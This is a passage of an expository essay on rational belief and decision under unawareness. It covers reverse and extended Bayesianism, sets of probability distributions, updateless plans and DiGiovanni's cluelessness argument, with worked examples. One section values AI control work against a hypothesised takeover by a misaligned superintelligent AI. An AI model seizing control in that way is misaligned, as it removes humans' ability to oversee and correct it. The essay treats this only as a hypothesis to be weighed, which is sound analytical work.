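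Suppose an agent gives four states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It then discovers a new consequence and gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2. Under reverse Bayesianism, the old states then have probabilities of 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. If the agent discovers a new action instead, each old state splits into two states whose probabilities add up to its old probability.

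Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get in total. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same gap, since it doesn't determine what probabilities an agent should start with. That seems right, but it means reverse Bayesianism wouldn't supply the policymaker's weight of 11/24 either.

The rule also gives poor results in some cases. If her old distribution was the merged one, with success at 23/48, she can reasonably keep that figure when she thinks of household size. But suppose all her trials took place in countries with small households, and she therefore put the campaign's chance of success at 7/11. She then realises that household size matters and that her country may have large households. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to stay at 7/11, although she now has reason to think her evidence was unrepresentative.

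### Counterexamples

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. They distinguish *refinement*, in which old possibilities divide, from *expansion*, in which the agent finds that its list of possibilities was incomplete. They give counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism in both cases.

In their example of refinement, you are deciding whether to go to the cinema. The film may be a thriller or a comedy, and it will be in French or German. You then realise that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. Suppose, for illustration, that you began with even odds. You now think the language is easy with probability 0.8, and that the film is a thriller with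 probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

In one example of expansion, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, although you had already considered both. Another example is special relativity, which changed physicists' opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. This example is less convincing because it includes both physicists becoming aware of the theory and their later acceptance of it.

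Defenders of the rule could say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the rule doesn't apply. Steele and Stefánsson think this reply is ad hoc and leaves the rule with little interest. Defenders could also say that the cinema-goer should have expected a thriller all along and is only correcting a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the cinema-goer couldn't have made the inference without first becoming aware of language difficulty.

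The best reply seems to be that in each story you first become aware of the new possibility, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing seems to prompt the second step. In the cinema case, you receive no new information about the film or its owner after you think of language difficulty.

They also consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity. It requires your new probabilities, conditional on the old list of possibilities being complete, to equal your old ones. For example, if you discover that the film could be a drama, your probability that it is a thriller, given that it is a thriller or a comedy, should stay the same. In cases of expansion, this rule permits some changes that reverse Bayesianism forbids. But when awareness grows by refinement, the old list was already complete, so the rule requires every old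 probability to stay the same, and the cinema example violates this requirement. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent could violate Awareness Rigidity in a case of expansion.

They conclude that no general rule separates the beliefs that a new idea affects from those it doesn't. The old ratios should stay the same when the new proposition isn't evidence for either side of the comparison. But these ratios should change when, for example, Alex discovers the red balls in his urn.

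The belief set fits these examples better than a single distribution does. Before the policymaker thinks of household size, her odds of success against failure are 7 to 4 under one distribution in the set and 9 to 17 under the other. Afterwards they are 23 to 25, which matches neither earlier ratio. She had a range of odds because a proposition she hadn't considered was relevant to the campaign's success, which is also why her odds should change when she considers it.

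### Learning and becoming aware at the same time

A person often hears of a new possibility and learns something about it in the same conversation. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) imagines a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient can't condition on this in the usual way, because he had no probability for C2.

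Piermont's rule, *extended Bayesianism*, requires the patient's new beliefs to be ones he could reach in two steps. First, he extends his old distribution to the finer possibilities without changing any old probability. Then he conditions on the evidence. If π̄ is the extended distribution and *S* is the evidence, his new probability for an event *E* is

*P*⁺(*E*) = π̄(*E* and *S*) / π̄(*S*).

If he divides C's 1/4 equally, C1 and C2 each get 1/8. Ruling out C2 then leaves A with 4/7, B with 2/7 and C1 with 1/7. If he divides C unequally, A could end up anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3. Either way, A must remain twice as likely as B, because the evidence doesn't rule out any part of either.

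The patient may reverse his preference between two bets only if the one he used to prefer covered a possibility that the evidence has ruled out. When the only evidence is the new distinction itself, the rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism.

The rule barely constrains beliefs when the evidence concerns a new question. Suppose the policymaker has a single distribution that gives the campaign a 23/48 chance of success. Someone tells her that household size matters and that households in her country are small. Each of her four old states includes cases with small households and cases with large ones, and she can divide each state's probability between them as she likes. So after learning that households are small, she can give success any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Piermont regards such evidence as a paradigm shift and thinks it appropriate that Bayesian principles alone don't determine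 the response. The model of Grant and colleagues gives 7/11, but only because it assumes that her old beliefs came from a full-awareness distribution that already connects household size with success.

Extended Bayesianism doesn't handle the cinema example either. Thrillers and comedies can both have easy or difficult language, so no possibility has been eliminated, and the rule keeps the odds even. Piermont does accept that becoming aware can itself be informative. In one example, a card player thinks his opponent is irrational, then discovers that the game has two variants and thinks it more likely that the opponent is playing sensibly by the other variant's rules. At the very least, a person who becomes aware of something learns that she had been unaware of it. This could supply the missing prompt for a second step, but we would have to include facts about the agent's own awareness among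 the possibilities.

### New possibilities that begin as ambiguous

In the model of Grant and colleagues, beliefs become more definite as awareness grows. *Learning under unawareness* (Grant, Meneghel and Tourky, 2022) describes the opposite effect. Its agent assigns wide probability ranges to newly discovered events, and these ranges narrow as it gathers evidence.

The agent begins with no information and considers every possible initial distribution. After *t* observations, it averages each initial distribution with the observed frequencies, giving the initial distribution a weight of α/(α + *t*), where α is a positive number that measures how slowly the agent learns. If an event has occurred in *n* of the *t* observations, its probability therefore ranges from *n*/(α + *t*) to (*n* + α)/(α + *t*).

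Suppose α is 2 and the agent has seen hygiene campaigns contain the disease in 9 of 18 outbreaks. The probability that the next campaign will succeed ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. In the last of these outbreaks, the agent also saw a vaccine for the first time, and it worked. The agent doesn't know what the vaccine would have done in the other 17 outbreaks, so it allows for every possibility.

| | Campaign | Vaccine |
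|---|---|---|
| Width of range after 18 outbreaks | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Width of range after 98 outbreaks | 0.02 | 0.19 |

After 18 outbreaks, the agent's set of distributions puts the vaccine's chance of success anywhere from 0.05 to 1. If the agent then sees the vaccine work in 60 of the next 80 outbreaks, the range narrows to between 0.61 and 0.80. With enough observations, the range shrinks towards a single value.

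The two models assume the agent has different information when it discovers something. The policymaker who thinks of household size immediately receives a correct probability for it, so her range disappears. The agent with the vaccine has only its observations, few of which concern the vaccine. Grant and colleagues mention two other papers, by Lehrer and Teper and by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid, in which finer states can also increase ambiguity.

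For most real discoveries, the vaccine model seems more accurate. A policymaker who has just thought of household size probably doesn't know how common small households were in the trials. Her beliefs may become more definite only after someone collects the data. But the vaccine model doesn't explain why her beliefs about the campaign were indefinite before she thought of household size, which is what the belief set is for.

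### Should an old plan still bind?

Some agents make a plan at the start and keep to it, like the resolute policymaker who picks B after heads. If such an agent later becomes aware of something relevant, it has to decide whether the plan still applies.

*Updatelessness* is the policy of following whatever plan would have been best before one learned anything. Suppose two countries are equally likely to suffer the next outbreak, and each could send the other vaccine doses. A policymaker cares only about her own country, which would gain 0.3 from receiving doses and lose 0.1 from sending them. Her neighbour can predict what she would do and will send doses only if she would have done the same. Before the outbreak, the plan to send doses is worth ½ × 0.3 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.1. If the outbreak then strikes the neighbour, sending doses can only harm her country. An updateless agent would still send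 them, whereas an agent that considers only future consequences would refuse.

Before she sends the doses, the policymaker considers for the first time that they may spoil on the journey. If she gives spoilage a probability *s*, the plan was really worth 0.15(1 − *s*) − 0.05 at the start.

| Policymaker | If *s* is 0.2 | If *s* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only what lies ahead | Refuses | Refuses |
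| Closed-minded updateless | Sends | Sends |
| Open-minded updateless | Sends | Refuses |

A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps the plan that looked best with its original awareness. An *open-minded* one follows the plan that would have looked best at the start with its current awareness. It still ignores that the outbreak struck the neighbour, but it accounts for the risk of spoilage. With *s* at 0.2, the plan was worth 0.07 at the start, so the agent still sends the doses. With *s* at 0.9, the plan was worth −0.035, so it refuses.

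The case for open-mindedness is that the policymaker adopted the plan because she thought it was the best one available. If she overlooked something that would have changed her mind, that reason no longer supports the plan. The case for closed-mindedness is that other people may depend on her keeping her word. If any new idea can reopen the agreement, someone who wants her to break it can keep suggesting possibilities until one changes her mind.

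Open-mindedness also requires her to separate becoming aware from learning. She may have thought of spoilage because she read a report that a shipment had spoiled. She then got both the idea and some evidence for it from the report, but she is supposed to use only the idea. She therefore needs the probability she would have given spoilage before reading the report, if she had thought of it. In the model of Grant and colleagues, this probability comes from the fully aware distribution. If Steele and Stefánsson are right that old and new beliefs are not clearly separate, this probability may not exist.

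She might then have only a range for *s*. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.9, the plan was better than refusing under one member and worse under another, so maximality permits her to send the doses or keep them. Her earlier promise then seems a good enough reason to send them.

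## Can an agent use such a set for possibilities it has not thought of?

Anyone who writes down the two members of the policymaker's set has thought of household size, so they are no longer unaware of it. This difficulty is behind the doubt about being unaware of a single "bit" at the end of Afonso's essay, *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*.

"She is unaware of a bit" can mean two things. An observer can mean a particular question, such as whether households are small. The policymaker can mean only that there is some yes-or-no question or other that she hasn't asked. The observer can derive two definite distributions, but she can derive almost nothing. Suppose she gives the campaign a 23/48 chance of success and suspects that the answer to some missing question matters. If the two answers would give chances *a* and *b*, and the first answer has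 probability *w*, then

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b* = 23/48.

The earlier figures satisfy this equation, with *w* = 11/24, *a* = 7/11 and *b* = 9/26. So do *w* = 23/48, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Any pair with one chance below 23/48 and the other above it fits some *w*, so she can't infer anything from her suspicion alone about how far apart the two members are.

Whether an agent can use the set depends on what else it knows. The set could be an observer's description of the agent, or the beliefs of an agent that has seen results vary without knowing why. It could also belong to an agent that uses placeholders for possibilities it has not thought of.

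### An observer's description

If the set is only an observer's description, the policymaker doesn't need to know what is in it. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and she could likewise hesitate between the campaign and the quarantine without being able to name household size as the reason. An observer can use the set to predict her choices or to judge them afterwards. She can do the same for her own earlier choices once she has thought of household size.

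The observer can't use the set to advise her, though, because telling her to consider both household sizes would make her aware of them. Maximality or maximin is then a prediction about how she will behave instead of a rule she could follow. For the prediction to be plausible, something has to make her act as if she were comparing the set's two members.

### Results that vary for unknown reasons

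In the example from Grant and colleagues, this something is the conflicting trials in other countries. They compare her position to some open problems in medicine, such as why people with Parkinson's disease have a lower risk of some other illnesses, including cancer. Doctors can observe the lower risk without knowing its cause.

A policymaker in this position can write down both members herself if she labels them by country instead of household size. One gives the probabilities of outcomes if her country is like the first in whatever respects matter, and the other gives them if it is like the second. Grant and colleagues suggest that someone who realises she is missing relevant factors may prefer the quarantine, whose chance of working she knows. They describe this as an instance of the precautionary principle. By the fully aware policymaker's figures, choosing the quarantine lowers her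 expected value by about 0.08, since the campaign is worth 23/48 and the quarantine 2/5.

But "my country is like the first one in whatever respects matter" is a proposition, and she has now considered it. If she still has no probability for it, it must be because she has too little evidence. Considering the proposition makes the set usable by turning her unawareness into an ordinary case of unknown probabilities, so the usual arguments for and against choosing a weight apply.

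Her set also covers only the variation she has seen. If some factor was the same in every trial country but differs in hers, the trials give her no sign of it.

### Knowing that one has missed something

Grant and colleagues call the policymaker "cognizant" of unknown differences between countries and deliberately avoid the word "aware." They cite earlier work by two of them, which argues that "I am aware that there exist propositions of which I am unaware" contradicts itself on plausible definitions of awareness.

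In the model of games in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012), a player who overlooks some of the possible moves can't believe that he has overlooked anything. He reasons within a smaller game that leaves those moves out, and he believes whatever is true throughout that game, including that he has overlooked nothing.

The contradiction depends on how the model treats "there is a proposition". Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, report that Halpern and Rêgo built a logic in which an agent can know that there is some fact it is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo's later version also lets the agent be unsure whether there is such a fact. Only some definitions produce the contradiction, so people can coherently say that they have probably missed something.

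Grant and Quiggin argue that a person can use induction to support the belief that she has overlooked some possibilities, even if she can't deduce it from her model of the situation. She has often discovered things she had never considered, so she can expect to do so again. She also sees that other people overlook things, and has no reason to think she is the exception. She might then adopt a rule of thumb against actions that this experience suggests are likely to have unforeseen consequences. In their example of a speculative trade, this caution prevents the trade.

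From induction of this sort, the agent can infer that something is missing but not whether it is good or bad. She can't derive the members of a belief set from it either, so she needs some way to represent what is missing.

### One stand-in with one utility

Karni and Vierø use a single stand-in, a consequence called "none of the above". As in their earlier model, a state assigns a consequence to each action. If a patient can take either of two medicines, and each may succeed, fail or do something she hasn't imagined, there are nine states, of which only four can be fully described.

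The agent has one probability distribution over the nine states and one utility for the unknown consequence, which is high if the unknown excites her and low if it frightens her. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unknown consequence *u*, and the patient has these illustrative probabilities:

| | Success | Failure | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
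| New medicine | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The old medicine is worth 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1*u*, so she takes the new one if *u* is above −1. If *u* is −3, the new medicine is worth 0.4 and she takes the old one, but she would still rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one. These choices would be inconsistent if she considered only success and failure, and Karni and Vierø propose such patterns as evidence that a person is aware of her own unawareness.

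Every bet in the model must be one that somebody could settle. Nobody could pay out "none of the above" in a state where both medicines do something familiar, because there would be nothing new to hand over. The model therefore allows such payments only in states where something new happens. This is enough to determine *u* from the agent's choices.

When the patient discovers a new consequence, the old describable states keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism. The total probability of something unknown can rise or fall. Karni and Vierø suggest that it fell as explorers mapped the Earth, because fewer regions remained to be found, but rose with the discovery of atoms and of DNA's structure, because people came to think they knew less than they had supposed.

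This model covers consequences that nobody has imagined, but the policymaker has imagined all three of her outcomes and is unaware of a cause. Household size isn't part of Karni and Vierø's states, so it can't produce a range of probabilities in their model. They also mention a model by Kochov that gives a set of distributions to an agent that knows its view may be incomplete, so economists don't agree that one distribution is enough.

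### Many stand-ins and a set of distributions

In his 2025 post, DiGiovanni uses many stand-ins and keeps a set. His agent is an impartial altruist choosing a strategy, and the construction goes as follows:

1. List the hypotheses about the future that the agent has thought of, and add the catch-all.
2. For each hypothesis, including the catch-all, describe some more specific worlds in which it is true. These are the stand-ins.
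3. Give every stand-in a value, and collect all the reasonable probability distributions over the stand-ins, conditional on each strategy.
4. Work out each strategy's expected value under each distribution.

For example, one hypothesis is that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes over. One stand-in for it is a world where the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips, and another is a world where it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. One distribution might give 80% of the hypothesis's probability to the first world and 20% to the second, and another might do the reverse. If the first world were worth 0 and the second 1, the hypothesis would be worth 0.2 under the first distribution and 0.8 under the second.

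In symbols, let *v*(*z*) be the value of stand-in *z*, *Z*ₕ the stand-ins for hypothesis *h*, and *p* a member of the belief set *P*. The expected value of strategy *s* under *p* is

EVₚ(*s*) = Σₕ Σ *v*(*z*) × *p*(*z* | *s*),

where the second sum is over the stand-ins in *Z*ₕ. Strategy *s* is better than strategy *t* if and only if EVₚ(*s*) > EVₚ(*t*) for every *p* in *P*. This is the comparison that maximality uses.

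Oddly, an action that is better than doing nothing may not be preferable to one that isn't. Suppose that doing nothing, like the earlier option D, gives a 0.4 chance of containing the disease. Option C, with a chance of 0.6, is better. Option A, which is certain to work with small households and certain to fail with large ones, is incomparable with both. The policymaker therefore has no reason to choose C over A just because C is better than doing nothing.

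In the epidemic example, Grant and colleagues calculate each member of the set by conditioning on an answer to the unconsidered question. The members of DiGiovanni's set come instead from the agent's own judgement about which distributions are reasonable, and the agent has thought of every stand-in it writes down. The stand-ins only indicate how varied the real possibilities might be. DiGiovanni accepts this, and calls the model "merely the least bad formalization of our vague epistemic state".

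He would also reject using Karni and Vierø's single utility for an altruist, because any exact value for the catch-all would be arbitrary. If the patient's *u* could reasonably be anything from −3 to 1, the new medicine would be worth between 0.4 and 0.8, and the two medicines would be incomparable. A single utility seems right for a patient, because her dread of the unknown is a fact about her that her choices can reveal. A range seems right for an altruist, because he wants to know how good the unknown consequences are for everyone, and he can't learn that from his own feelings about them.

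#### Why the set might be wide

DiGiovanni thinks the catch-all has so few constraints that the set must be very wide. One reason is that the hypotheses we have thought of may not be a fair sample. A person who likes to act may think more readily of reasons to act, and a cautious person of dangers.

Suppose someone has thought of ten equally important considerations, and seven of them favour a project. If she is as likely to notice a favourable consideration as an unfavourable one, about 70% of all the considerations are probably favourable. If she is twice as likely to notice a favourable one, the figure is 54%. If she is three times as likely, it is 44%, and the project looks bad. She would need to know how biased she is before she could use her list, but DiGiovanni thinks we have little idea how biased we are or in which direction.

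Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, replied that this would be good news, because if discovering a new consideration tells us how our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act. DiGiovanni answered that our information points in several directions, so the overall correction is unclear. In the example, the answer changes at a bias of 2.3 to 1. Rahman's reply works if the agent can safely place her bias on one side of that ratio, but not if values on both sides remain reasonable.

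He also thinks dividing the future into finer categories won't remove the imprecision. Someone might sort futures by how hard it is to tell whether an AI system is sentient, how much the public sympathises with AI systems, and how cooperative those systems are. Each added feature multiplies the number of categories, and each category still contains very different futures and needs its own catch-all.

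### An AI safety example

DiGiovanni applies the model to work on AI control. He sorts the long-term future by whose values become permanent before civilisation spreads into space: rogue AIs, relatively benevolent humans or relatively malevolent humans. The catch-all covers everything else. The net effect of the work is the sum of the changes it makes to each future's probability, each multiplied by that future's value.

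Two rows of his table differ in a single estimate, the value of a future with benevolent humans in charge.

| Future | Change in probability | Value in first row | Contribution | Value in second row | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AIs | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
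| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect | | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

The changes in probability must add up to zero, so the change for malevolent humans is +0.001. In both rows, the work makes a rogue AI future less likely by two percentage points, as intended. Whether this is good depends on what replaces that future. Nearly half of the probability taken from it goes to futures worth nothing, so the work has a positive effect only if a benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of a rogue AI future.

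A value of 0.2 means that a future run by relatively benevolent humans would be worse than one run by rogue AIs. DiGiovanni allows for this because humans might be unusually stubborn about philosophy, or less cooperative than AI systems. In another pair of rows, he keeps the values fixed but supposes that the work makes a rogue AI future more likely, perhaps because it makes companies complacent. The net effect then falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

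DiGiovanni calls the model illustrative and says he made up the numbers. He thinks this supports his case, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The example shows that the sign can change within these ranges, but the main dispute is whether the ranges are reasonable. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable set contains even one distribution under which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per 100 dollars. If they are right, distributions with a negative effect don't belong in the set, and the work is better than doing nothing.

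### The argument that altruists have no reason to prefer any action

In June 2026, DiGiovanni restated his case as an argument with three premises. The argument concerns preferences based only on an impartial comparison of consequences for everyone.

- *The normative premise.* To justify such a preference for A over B, we have to be able to say that A has better expected consequences. By this he means that we in some sense expect an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, to give A the higher expected value.
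- *The conceptual premise.* If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting that idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it.
- *The empirical premise.* Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that impartial concern for consequences gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since we may still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, for example. He also says the argument doesn't depend on representing beliefs by a set of distributions, so an objection to the set isn't enough to refute the argument.

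DiGiovanni's empirical premise relies partly on the kind of induction that Grant and Quiggin describe. People who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project, so they have probably missed others. His defence also includes the more familiar claim that the unknown effects don't cancel out. He expects the most useful criticism to concern the normative premise and the part of the conceptual premise that rules out best guesses.

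#### Going with a best guess

Lewis, one of the critics he answers, argues that our guesses about which actions are better are at least slightly more reliable than chance. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and judging the effects of our actions seems to require similar thinking. A slight advantage over chance would be enough to rank any two actions.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked our guesses about total consequences against the truth. The forecasting record is weak evidence that these guesses are reliable, and the biases in what occurs to us are evidence that they aren't. He sees no clear way to weigh this evidence, and thinks an intuition about how to weigh it would raise the same problem.

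Lewis also needs the guesses to track how much is at stake, as well as which action is better. If a guess is right 51% of the time, but gains 1 when it is right and loses 1.1 when it is wrong, following it has a negative expected value (0.51 − 0.539 = −0.029). But DiGiovanni also needs a strong assumption, that it is reasonable to think our most careful judgements might be worse than useless. That would be hard to believe about forecasts of the next few years, but it is less hard to believe about judgements of how AI control would affect the whole future of the universe.

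#### Starting from simple arguments

Another response is to trust a simple argument for an action until someone gives a good reason to think that complicated effects outweigh it. Elias Schmied, commenting on the 2026 summary, takes this attitude to projects that promote wisdom, cooperation and altruism. He has considered some proposed dangers, such as commitment races, in which rivals hurry to bind themselves to their demands before others do. He remains sceptical that these dangers outweigh the projects' intuitive benefits.

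DiGiovanni replies to such arguments that a rule of thumb gives an altruist a reason only if it tracks total consequences. We could ignore the complicated effects if they were small or cancelled out, but he expects that together they will matter a great deal.

Suppose a project has a direct benefit of 1 and other effects between −10 and +10, so its total lies between −9 and +11. The direct benefit shifts the range up by 1 but doesn't settle whether the total is positive or negative. Someone could still choose the project for its direct benefit when they have no other basis for choosing, and this seems a sensible way to break a deadlock. DiGiovanni can accept this way of choosing while denying that it shows the project has better consequences overall.

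#### Deferring to better-informed judges

He also discusses an objection from Hare and from Tarsney and co-authors that incomparability conflicts with plausible principles of deference. The policymaker's options A and B, each of which works for only one household size, can illustrate the conflict. A coin toss decides which option goes into the left envelope and which into the right. Someone then adds 0.01 to the value of the option in the right envelope.

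The left envelope is worth 0.5 under both members of the set and the right one is worth 0.51, so she prefers the right. A judge with the same values and beliefs who has looked inside both envelopes sees either A against B plus 0.01 or B against A plus 0.01, and has no preference in either case. She knows, without looking, that this better-informed judge would not share her preference.

She could defend herself by pointing to a different judge, who knows the household size but not how the coin landed. That judge prefers the right envelope, as she does. Both judges know more than she does, but they disagree, so she can't defer to both.

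DiGiovanni replies that deference principles don't show which of two options has better expected consequences, so they can't justify a preference between them. That is true of A and B, but the principles may still count against a theory that leaves the two incomparable. If she regarded A and B as equally good, both judges would agree with her about the envelopes.

#### Everyday and cosmic decisions

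Ngo objects that we also overlook things and lack precise models when we make ordinary decisions. Presumably we aren't clueless about those decisions, so it is unclear why we should be clueless about the impartial good.

For DiGiovanni, two actions become incomparable once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details we don't know. He argues that in everyday matters we understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases, so reasonable ways of filling in the details give the same answer. He thinks we have neither advantage when we judge effects on the whole universe.

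The threshold's definition is clear enough, but applying it requires deciding which ways of filling in the details are reasonable, and people disagree about that. The threshold also doesn't separate everyday decisions from cosmic ones. The policymaker may know that the campaign is the best way to contain the disease this year, but have no idea whether containing it will be better for everyone who ever lives. At some point between one year and all of time, she no longer knows whether the campaign is better, and the threshold doesn't identify that point.

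When another commenter asked how often people are in this position, DiGiovanni answered that, from an impartial point of view, we are probably clueless at present about which of any two actions is better, even when the two are running the hygiene campaign and deliberately spreading the disease. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that a premise must be false, since some actions are obviously better than others. DiGiovanni replies that we can't see by intuition which action has better total consequences, because the sum is too complex. We can condemn spreading the disease on other grounds, but many altruists will find it easier to give up one of his premises than the belief that spreading the disease also makes the world worse.

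#### Setting aside what we can't assess

The last reply, which DiGiovanni calls bracketing, is to reject the normative premise. Under bracketing, altruists should ignore the effects they are clueless about and act on the rest. DiGiovanni grants that anyone who accepts this should arguably focus on near-term problems, where they can assess more of the effects.

His objection is that the result depends on how we group the effects. Suppose a project has four effects, with these illustrative values under the two members of a belief set:

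| Effect | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated now | +1 | +1 |
| Size of later generations | +5 | −6 |
| Pace of later research | −7 | +4 |
| Everything else | +10 | −10 |

If we take the effects one at a time, only the effect on patients has a definite sign, so we set the others aside and approve the project, at +1. If we instead count later generations and research as one effect, it is worth −2 under both members of the set, so we can assess it. Adding the +1 for patients gives a total of −1, and we reject the project.

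A supporter of bracketing therefore needs a reason to divide the effects one way rather than another. They could divide them by person, because an altruist cares about people and doesn't care in the same way about categories such as "the pace of research". That might make the grouping less arbitrary, but the supporter would still have to explain why someone who cares about everyone should ignore effects on people when we can't assess those effects.
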